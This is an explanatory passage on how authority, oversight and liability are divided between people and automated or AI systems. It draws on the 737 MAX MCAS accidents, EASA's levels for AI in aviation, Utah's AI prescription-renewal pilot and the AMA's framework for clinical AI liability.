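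Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, tended to lift the nose when it was already high. If the sensor showed too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second for up to 9.3 seconds, or about 2.5 degrees in total. This was roughly half of the stabilizer's nose-down range. A pilot could stop the movement with a thumb switch, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the reading was still too high.

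The pilots' manuals and training did not describe MCAS. Boeing expected pilots to treat a malfunction as a "runaway stabilizer", a known failure with a memorized checklist that ends with switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. But a runaway stabilizer normally keeps moving, while MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, also found that this aircraft's warning that its two angle sensors disagreed did not work. A different crew had faced the same fault on the previous flight and landed safely after switching off the motor. Their written report did not mention switching it off, so the next crew could not learn from it.

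Boeing's safety analysis also relied on guidance that assumes pilots will respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS movements in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall while the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. According to a US House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

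The pilots formally had full authority over MCAS, but that authority was hard to use. Pulling back on the control column stopped automatic stabilizer movements on earlier 737s but did not stop MCAS. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switch before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines to use the runaway stabilizer checklist, so the Ethiopian crew knew more. They switched off the stabilizer motor, but they were flying so fast that air pressure on the stabilizer kept them from moving it by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

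### Who answered for the accidents

Official accident investigations aim to prevent further accidents and do not determine who is to blame. The KNKT listed nine contributing factors without ranking them, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, reliance on a single sensor, information missing from the manuals, a repair shop's faulty adjustment of the sensor, the incomplete report from the previous flight and the crew's handling of the emergency.

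Investigators disagreed more openly about the second accident. Ethiopia's final report of 2022 attributed it to MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the report said too little about the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high thrust. Both criticisms can be fair. A crew can make mistakes in an emergency that a better design would have spared them. (The section on liability discusses the "moral crumple zone", a term for people who absorb the blame for a system they barely control.)

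In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and about $244 million to the government as a penalty. The department prosecuted one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute the company.

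The FAA had also not properly checked the division of work. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's evidence was adequate. Boeing had made the function more powerful during development, and different groups had received information about it in fragments.

The FAA approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. The system now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot push the nose down further than pilots can correct with the control column. Pilots also train for it in a simulator.

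### Levels of AI in European aviation

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes how it intends to divide authority between people and AI. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The table summarizes the paper's six levels.

| Level | Who decides | Who can intervene | What the user needs explained | Example |
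|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The person | The person, who has full authority | Nothing beyond what existing cockpit design rules require | A display that highlights nearby aircraft |
| 1B: assistance | The person, with suggestions from the AI | The person, who has full authority | Enough to judge a suggestion | A tool that proposes a diversion airport |
| 2A: cooperation | The AI, within fixed tasks, or the person, with the AI carrying out the decision | The person, who can check every decision and stop every action | What the AI has decided or done | A system that configures the aircraft for landing |
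| 2B: collaboration | Both, and they can redistribute tasks during the flight | The person, who can stop every action, although the AI takes some decisions alone | Enough to discuss a plan and reject it | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The AI | The person, when an alert shows that safety requires it | Enough to know when to override the AI | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
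| 3B: unsupervised automation | The AI | Nobody during the operation | Nothing, because there is no user | A fully autonomous flight |

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions. (Researchers have proposed similar levels for clinical AI, as the next section explains.)

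A system's level depends on its most advanced capability and stays the same throughout a flight, even if the crew uses only its simpler functions. This prevents a company from classifying a system by its least advanced mode. If in doubt, the company should assume the higher level, which brings stricter requirements.

Boeing's experimental taxi system shows how hard it can be to apply the rule about the most advanced capability. The system receives instructions from ground control, plans a route and steers the aircraft between the gate and the runway. The pilots confirm the route and can take over at any time. But the system repeats the controller's instructions over the radio without waiting for the pilots' approval, so they have only partial authority over that step. Partial authority is a feature of Level 2B, but the concept paper's case study puts the system in Level 2A because it resembles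 that level in every other respect. This conflicts with the rule. A mistaken readback might matter, because controllers rely on readbacks to check that a crew has understood them.

MCAS would have had no level under EASA's 2024 scheme, which classifies only systems that use machine learning. If EASA had applied the same questions to it, MCAS would have failed the test for Level 2A, because its pilots did not know it was making decisions and so could not check them.

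### What a company has to show before approval

In its guidance, EASA asks a company to write down who will use the system, what training and skills it assumes they have, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the AI. The description has to cover situations in which the system performs badly. The company should also involve pilots, controllers or other users in planning and testing, and document their involvement. If Boeing had written such a description for MCAS, it would at least have had to state that it was relying on pilots to respond to a failed sensor.

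Human factors rules for large aircraft already require a cockpit design that helps prevent crew errors and lets the crew manage those that still occur. For AI at Level 1B and above, EASA also requires explanations to be clear, valid, relevant to the decision and given at a useful moment. For instance, a system should notify the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because this will change how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, a long explanation may be worse than a short one, so the user should be able to ask for details later.

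The guidance also covers what happens when conditions differ from those in testing. In one case study, a camera system that helps pilots find the runway stops guiding them when it detects an image unlike those it was designed for or estimates that its uncertainty is high. The chest X-ray software from the earlier sections could do the same with images from bedside machines, although reliably recognizing unfamiliar images is technically difficult.

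A company must provide a way to record the AI system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the crew in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct an accident. Airborne systems need a memory unit that can survive a crash. The AI Act's logging rules for X-ray software are less demanding.

In 2024, EASA did not consider models that continue to learn after approval. It also said that it would not at first accept machine learning in components that need either of the two highest levels of software assurance, which apply where a failure would be most dangerous.

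### A diversion airport at two levels

Suppose an airliner cannot land at its destination because of a storm. The aircraft has 3,000 kg of fuel and burns 40 kg a minute. It must land with at least 1,200 kg, enough for 30 minutes, so the crew can use 1,800 kg, which lasts 45 minutes. Airport East is 20 minutes away. Airport West is 35 minutes away in the opposite direction, but it has a longer runway and the airline employs mechanics there. An AI system ranks West above East.

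At Level 1B, the system displays this suggestion and the pilot decides. She needs to know how old West's weather report is and that the suggestion is based partly on the airline's convenience. She could wait for a runway for only 45 − 35 = 10 minutes at West before using her reserve, compared with 25 minutes at East. If the report is an hour old and fog is forming, she may well choose East. She then enters the new route and informs air traffic control.

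At Level 2B, the system might choose West, change the route and inform air traffic control while the pilot deals with another problem. She can still reverse the decision, but not indefinitely. If the aircraft flies towards West for *t* minutes, it needs *t* minutes to return to where it started and another 20 to reach East. To keep her reserve, she needs

*t* + *t* + 20 ≤ 45, so *t* ≤ 12.5 minutes

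After 12.5 minutes the override still works, but she can no longer use it to reach East with the required fuel. At least for that choice, the override has become what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

| | Level 1B | Level 2B |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's main task | Compare the airports and choose one | Notice the system's choice and judge whether to reverse it |
| If she does nothing | The aircraft stays on its current route | The aircraft flies to West |
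| What she needs from the system | Reasons, data sources and alternatives | The same, plus notice before the turn and the time left to reverse it |
| Likely mistake | Accepting the suggestion too quickly | Noticing a bad choice too late |

Level 2B reduces the pilot's tasks but gives them more to keep track of. The company would need to show that pilots with a realistic workload notice a poor choice well within 12.5 minutes. Testing pilots who have nothing else to do would repeat the weakness of Boeing's MCAS tests.

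At Level 2B, EASA also wants AI to be able to detect a pilot's poor decision in an emergency, raise an alert and propose a better option, which the pilot can reject. This might help a tired pilot who insists on flying to the original destination. But EASA's example of a Level 2B system, a virtual co-pilot called Proxima, is imaginary, because the agency found no compelling real example of Level 2 outside research. The Level 2B requirements are therefore partly predictions about what such a system could do and how pilots would treat it.

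### Where the rules stand

Most of this is still guidance. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

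EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, where the responsible person may be far away or absent. It also covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

EASA presents its formal proposal as a response to the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems. Like the reform proposed for medical devices, it would work through the sector's own rules. Aviation is a favourable test of this approach because airlines already have extensive duties towards their crews. EASA also lists the licensing rules for pilots and air traffic controllers among those it may amend, so it can change training requirements as well as system design. The Medical Devices Regulation gives the Commission no comparable power over how hospitals train physicians.

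### Strengths and weaknesses of deciding early

The main advantage of this approach is that the company must justify the human role while it can still change the design. Under most guidance for engineers, the person who uses a tool must find out what it can do. In its conference paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, a question Boeing would have found hard to answer for MCAS.

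However, an early decision can also entrench a mistake. The FAA certified the 737 MAX under a demanding process that failed to catch the false assumption about pilots. An authority has to test such assumptions itself or have someone independent do so, and it has to review them again when the manufacturer changes the design.

The process is also slow. In October 2024 EASA was aiming to introduce Level 2 around 2035, although some Level 1 systems were already going through certification. Delay could allow accidents that AI might have prevented, and the agency acknowledges that some applications clearly improve safety. Even so, Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that about two-thirds of the professionals who answered a survey rejected at least one proposed use.

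One level for a whole system may also be too coarse. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Yi, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, argues that being able to make a decision differs from having the right to make it. Yi proposes that regulators and operators specify which decisions AI may take, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may take in an emergency, subject to later review. For the diversion, the system might be allowed to turn away from a storm on its own but need the pilot's consent to choose an airport. These rules would be more precise than a single level, but a crew would have more to remember under pressure.

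EASA's method works best for tasks with clear limits. Taxiing has a map, a speed limit and a controller who gives instructions in a standard form. A patient, however, may have three diseases and an incomplete record, and no company could list every such combination in advance. The method therefore suits reading one type of X-ray better than deciding on a patient's treatment.

### What medicine and building could adopt

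A hospital could adopt several of these practices without waiting for a new law. Before switching on sepsis alerts, it could write down who must respond to them and what happens when the software fails. It could rehearse the alerts with staff on a busy ward, with the usual interruptions, as well as testing the model silently. It could also record how staff responded to each alert.

Other parts of the system are harder to copy. Airline pilots qualify for each type of aircraft and return regularly to a simulator, where an instructor can safely make equipment fail. A physician's licence covers a whole field, and hospitals rarely rehearse the failure of a particular AI tool. Aviation also learns from incidents because the law requires crews to report many of them and gives some protection to people who report honest mistakes. The Lion Air case shows how important the quality of these reports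 is. In medicine, a missed tumour may look like ordinary bad luck for years, so nobody knows there is an incident to report.

Thousands of flights use the same type of aircraft, which spreads the cost of certification and soon reveals some faults. Most buildings are one of a kind, so certifying an AI system afresh for each would cost too much. An authority could instead approve a drafting tool for a narrow task, such as designing simply supported floor beams within a stated range of spans and loads, and require the tool to produce no design outside that range. The engineer in responsible charge would still have to check the tool's inputs against the real building.

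## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Utah has approved an AI system for one narrow medical task, renewing prescriptions. Since January 2026, a chatbot made by Doctronic has handled renewal requests from patients in the state. Physicians approved every renewal in the first phase. In the last phase, the AI is to issue renewals itself and physicians will check only a sample.

State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules so that a company can test AI under supervision. The office published its contract with Doctronic, dated October 2025, as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to a year.

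### What the system may renew

The contract lists 192 medicines, including birth control and common drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

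The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memorandum itself gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter. The list also includes blood thinners, for which the memorandum later proposes laboratory tests.

A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for anything more recent. It then asks about her condition, how well the medicine works, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal can go to her pharmacy.

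A physician licensed in Utah takes over if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information, such as a newer prescription for a different dose. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

### What replaces a physician's approval

The contract reduces the physicians' part in three phases.

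| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, a physician can stop a mistaken renewal. In phase two, a physician still reviews every renewal, but the patient may have taken the pills before a mistake is found. In phase three, 90–95% of renewals get no physician review unless the system flags them or the patient or pharmacist asks for a physician.

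Oversight then depends on the limits people set beforehand, what they find in the samples, and whether they stop the system when something is wrong. In Utah, different people are responsible for these tasks. Before the launch, clinicians advising the state had several riskier drugs removed from the list. Doctronic's own physicians review the cases. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

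The contract does not specify what should lead the Office to do so. It lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase and no number of serious errors that would lead to the pilot's suspension. Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, is stricter. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

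Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report with the numbers of renewals accepted and denied, the number that physicians reviewed, how often they agreed, any complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The company must also report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". This condition could leave some harms unreported, because a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may not think to tell Doctronic, which renewed her blood thinner through its website.

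The contract makes Doctronic responsible for running and monitoring the system, and patients keep their right to sue. But the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician who relies on the AI, has no contact with the patient and serves only as the named prescriber. The name on such a prescription therefore no longer identifies someone who must answer to the division for it. NSPE's ethics board would call the engineering equivalent of this arrangement plan-stamping.

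The contract does not require malpractice insurance. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* tells patients that the programme has it, and the company describes its policy as the first of its kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). (The next section discusses who pays for harm.)

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose independent reviewers check 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the reviewers might have drawn a lucky sample. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding no errors in *n* unrelated cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

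(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 250 cases this gives 3/250 = 1.2%. At any higher rate, a clean run of 250 would have been less than 5% likely.

| Cases without a serious error | Rates ruled out | Serious errors still possible per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Above 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 300 |
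| 1,250 | Above 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 10 |

The strength of the phase two result therefore depends heavily on how many cases physicians review. The contract requires them to review all 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases. If physicians reviewed only 100, a clean result would rule out rates above 3%, which is weaker than the result from phase one.

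Rare harms can easily escape a sample of this size. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance (0.999²⁵⁰) of not appearing among the first 250. The overall rate may also hide a dangerous drug. If only 10 of the 250 patients take a blood thinner, 10 clean cases rule out error rates above about 26% for that group. (The shortcut 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases.)

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize serious errors. The memorandum mentions patients who take a common type of antidepressant and have since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable. Surescripts' prescription records do not include diagnoses, so the AI may approve the renewal if a patient does not mention the bipolar diagnosis. A physician who reads the same answers may agree, and the case would then count as free of serious error.

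A review that finds no problems applies only to the version tested. Doctronic's safety plan includes using clinical outcomes to train the system further. A new model, a longer list of drugs or a lower threshold for approval could each change the error rate, and earlier cases would be of little use for estimating the new rate.

Monthly samples can detect some of these changes. Suppose the system issues 10,000 renewals a month, physicians check 500 of them, and an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1%. The sample will contain about five errors, and the chance that it contains none is under 1%. By the time physicians find them, about 100 patients will have received a wrong renewal. If the rate is 0.1%, about ten patients will be affected, and there is a 61% chance that the sample will contain none of the errors.

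Reviewing a fixed percentage of renewals works poorly when there are few of them. With 200 renewals a month, a 5% sample is ten cases, and physicians would see no errors about 90% of the time even if the error rate were 1%. Requiring a minimum number of reviews each month would solve this, as would reviewing every renewal for the riskiest drugs.

### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reported them as percentages, which the table shows as numbers per 100 requests.

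| | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| The first physician agreed | 66 |
| The first physician asked for more information, but a second considered renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Neither physician considered renewal appropriate | 2 |
| **AI passed the request to a physician** | **28** |
| The physician agreed that the AI should not renew | 19 |
| The physician considered the AI overly cautious | 9 |

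The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. The second figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have given the second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved.

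If the two pilots count agreement the same way, neither figure meets the 98% that Utah requires of Legion. But a physician may ask for more information without having found a dangerous mistake. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most.

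These figures come from a small sample, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests in response to the overly cautious decisions. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but the tuned system would need a new test of how often it approves requests it should not.

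### Confirmed and delegated action

Researchers have begun to classify medical AI by how much it may do without a person, much as EASA does for aircraft. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels. The last column shows how they apply to prescriptions.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Provides information | Lists a medicine's side effects |
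| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends a decision | Advises a physician to renew a prescription |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must authorize | Fills in the renewal for a physician to approve |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, with no approval of the individual case | Sends the pharmacy a renewal for a listed drug |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts what it does | Adjusts a patient's treatment over several months |

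A2 and A3 differ in whether a person authorizes each case before the AI acts. Under these definitions, Doctronic's system is at A2 in phase one and A3 in phase two. Physicians read every case in both phases, but in phase two they read it too late to prevent the renewal.

Authorization at A2 must be explicit and informed. If a physician approved renewals at the speed ProPublica reported at Cigna, the system would be only nominally at A2.

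Liu and Liu classify each task within its workflow, so Doctronic's system could be at A3 for a cholesterol drug and at A2 for a blood thinner. EASA instead gives a whole system the level of its most advanced capability. Classifying by task suits medicine, where the same software may do both safe and dangerous things.

They also propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice" would record what the AI may do and under which conditions, and an "autonomy safety case" would link that authority to evidence from the place where the system is used. If the conditions no longer hold, the organization should reduce the AI's authority or suspend it. Under this rule, Doctronic might have to return to phase one after a major update. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and accept that some tasks may stay at A1 or A2.

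Few AI systems in healthcare appear to have gone further than that. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, introduce or use "agentic" AI, which companies promote as able to carry out several steps towards a goal on its own. They found that these systems operate under near-total human oversight because of concerns about safety, regulation and liability. The participants did not agree on what "agentic" means, and the researchers warn that this vagueness allows developers, hospitals and regulators to blame one another when a system fails.

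Twenty interviews cannot show how common delegated action is, and most participants worked in research or development, not full-time patient care. The interviews ended in December 2025, just before Utah announced its pilot. Still, the pilot fits the finding so far, since the company advertised AI renewals while physicians were approving every one.

### The case for automatic renewals

Patients whose prescriptions have run out may need an appointment just to continue a medicine they have taken for years. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and says that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The AI could reduce this wait to minutes and free physicians from routine requests, leaving them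 more time for patients.

The memorandum cites an estimate that links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, because people also stop taking medicines that they cannot afford or that make them feel ill. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including when the medicine is unaffordable. After three months, the Office had heard from people who valued being able to use the service in different languages and at any hour, but it had no robust evidence of benefits.

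The Office's better argument is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than people imagine. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests, giving each limited attention. Utah's pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Doctronic's AI asks more questions than either process requires.

The memorandum itself describes this as "not a complete defense". A local pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency department clinician can examine her. Missing records also matter most in long-term illness, because a dose that was right last year may be wrong if the patient's kidneys have weakened since.

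Doctronic also cites its own study, in which the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care video and online consultations. The study is weak support for the pilot because both founders co-wrote it, and because deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription is no longer safe.

### Objections from physicians and regulators

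On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients might otherwise spend years on an outdated treatment. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its test results with the state medical board.

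The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that practising specialists had reviewed the plan before the launch, and that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. That is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it does not answer the board's objection to renewals without a physician's approval, which would begin in phase two.

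The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, also objects because it sees a refill request as a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It argues that high agreement rates alone do not show that an AI system is safe to use independently. The Utah figures measure agreement between two readers of the same questionnaire, so they cannot show what the questionnaire missed.

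In response to some of the criticism, the Office proposed in its memorandum of 6 May to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and pass the request to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients on these blood thinners would also need current laboratory results and regular visits to a physician.

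The Office did not require access to a patient's full medical record for renewal. It recommended that Doctronic ask each patient to share their record or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined both. A requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help, such as those without a regular physician. The drawback is that the AI will have the least information about some of the patients whom no one else is following.

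The Office also wanted Doctronic to remove the claim in its terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the licensing board, lists clearer liability terms, better access to records and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot. The Office and the board have set up a joint working group.

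It is unsettled whether the FDA has authority over Doctronic's AI. The FDA regulates medical devices, but Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The exemption for clinical decision support would be hard to apply in phase three, because it covers software that supports a health professional, and most renewals would involve no professional except the pharmacist. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports, however, that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

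### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, which cover prescription renewals, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). This time the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). This addresses one weakness of Doctronic's early data.

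The acne pilot gives AI a harder task than renewing prescriptions. When Doctronic's system renews a prescription, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the medicine, and the patient has usually taken it for some time. To write a first prescription, the AI must recognize the condition, rule out others that look similar and choose a treatment the patient may never have tried. Even thousands of safe renewals would not show that it can make these decisions.

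## Dividing responsibility and liability for clinical AI

If Doctronic's AI renews the wrong medicine without a physician's review, Doctronic is the obvious party for the injured patient to sue. Most clinical AI involves more parties. A company builds the software, a hospital buys and maintains it, and a physician acts on its output, so each can blame the other two when a patient is harmed. In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a way to divide the responsibility.

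### The AMA's framework

The AMA published its framework on 29 October, building on its earlier guidance for organizations that use clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework gives developers, healthcare organizations and physicians distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that physicians cannot be the only safeguard when others control much of how AI is developed and deployed (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses from lawsuits.

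Two weeks later, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). An older AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, covers autonomous AI. The table combines these positions.

| Party | What it knows or controls | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the tests and the known weaknesses | Liability when its product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended; disclosure of limitations and performance data; adequate insurance; liability for failures and misdiagnoses by autonomous systems |
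| Healthcare organization | Which tools its staff have to use | Responsibility for harmful errors that result from a tool it requires |
| Physician | The patient, and her own decision | Protection from liability when she uses the tool as intended |

According to the older policy, which states the reasoning most clearly, liability should fall on whoever is "best positioned to know the AI system risks" and to prevent the harm. Calabresi developed a similar idea in law and economics, the "cheapest cost avoider", in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If X-ray software misses tumours behind the heart, the company can correct this once for all its customers, while physicians would have to compensate for it on every image. Making the company pay for the missed tumours gives it a reason to correct the software.

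The AMA does not always follow this principle. Its older policy assigns "all applicable liability" to anyone who mandates the use of AI. Under that policy, a hospital that required its radiologists to use the X-ray software would be liable even for harm caused by a flaw the company had hidden from it.

The AMA also represents physicians, who would benefit from the new laws, and it has opposed even modest duties for them. A federal rule requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms. In *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024), the AMA supports a ban on such discrimination but strongly opposes new liability for physicians who use AI.

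The proposed protection may be weaker than it looks because it depends on what "as intended" means. If the company instructs physicians to read every image independently, a physician who accepts the software's output without doing so has not used it as intended. A company could therefore shift liability back to physicians by requiring checks that they don't have time to do.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, and argue that the opacity of many systems makes flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Not all physicians expect to be protected. A speaker on an AMA panel, quoted in Medical Economics, said that physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and wanted developers to disclose more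 for that reason.

### One missed tumour

Suppose the maker of the X-ray software discovers in March that the software misses many tumours behind the heart. The maker releases an update and warns its customers. The hospital postpones the update because installing it would take the system offline for a night, and nobody tells the radiologists about the weakness. In June the software flags nothing on a patient's X-ray. The physician looks at the image briefly, agrees with the software and reports a normal chest. A year later, another hospital finds a large tumour behind the patient's heart.

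| Party | What it would answer for | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Selling software with a weakness that better testing might have revealed | It corrected the fault and warned the hospital |
| Hospital | Postponing the update and not passing on the warning | The update would not have changed the result |
| Physician | Her own reading of the image | A competent radiologist could have missed the tumour, and nobody had told her about the weakness |

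Under the AMA's principle, the hospital bears most of the responsibility from March because it knew about the danger and could have removed it. The company is still responsible for the original weakness if it should have found it before the sale. Although the physician could not have installed the update, she could have looked at the image for longer.

### Proving negligence

In most countries, an injured patient normally has to prove negligence. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the standard that duty requires, and that this failure caused her harm.

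The physician is judged against what a competent radiologist would have done. She was probably negligent if the tumour was plain to see, whatever the software displayed. If most radiologists would have missed it, she probably was not, even if the updated software would have found it. This standard can change as medical practice does. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that it may come to include the use of AI, so a physician could be negligent for working without it. The AMA lists liability for not using AI among its concerns in state legislation.

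A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of physicians it employs, but many US hospitals engage physicians as independent contractors, which makes the hospital's liability harder to establish. A hospital can also be negligent itself. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a hospital must take reasonable care to maintain safe equipment and to adopt and enforce adequate policies. A skipped safety update and a warning that never reached the radiologists are the kinds of failure these duties cover.

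Causation would be harder to prove. Suppose the old version finds 60% of tumours behind the heart and the update finds 85%. Of 100 such tumours, the old version misses 40. If the update still finds everything the old version found, it catches 25 of those 40. The chance that it would have caught this patient's tumour is therefore

25/40 = 62.5%

Civil courts in the United States and England generally ask whether a claim is more likely to be true than not, so the patient would pass this part of the test. But if the update found only 80% of tumours, the chance would be 20/40 = 50%, and she would narrowly fail.

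The hospital might add that a flag helps only if the physician believes it. If she accepts three out of four correct flags, the chance falls from 62.5% to about 47%. English law limits this argument, because the House of Lords held in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that a second act of negligence would have caused the harm anyway. The hospital would have to show that a competent radiologist could reasonably have dismissed the flag.

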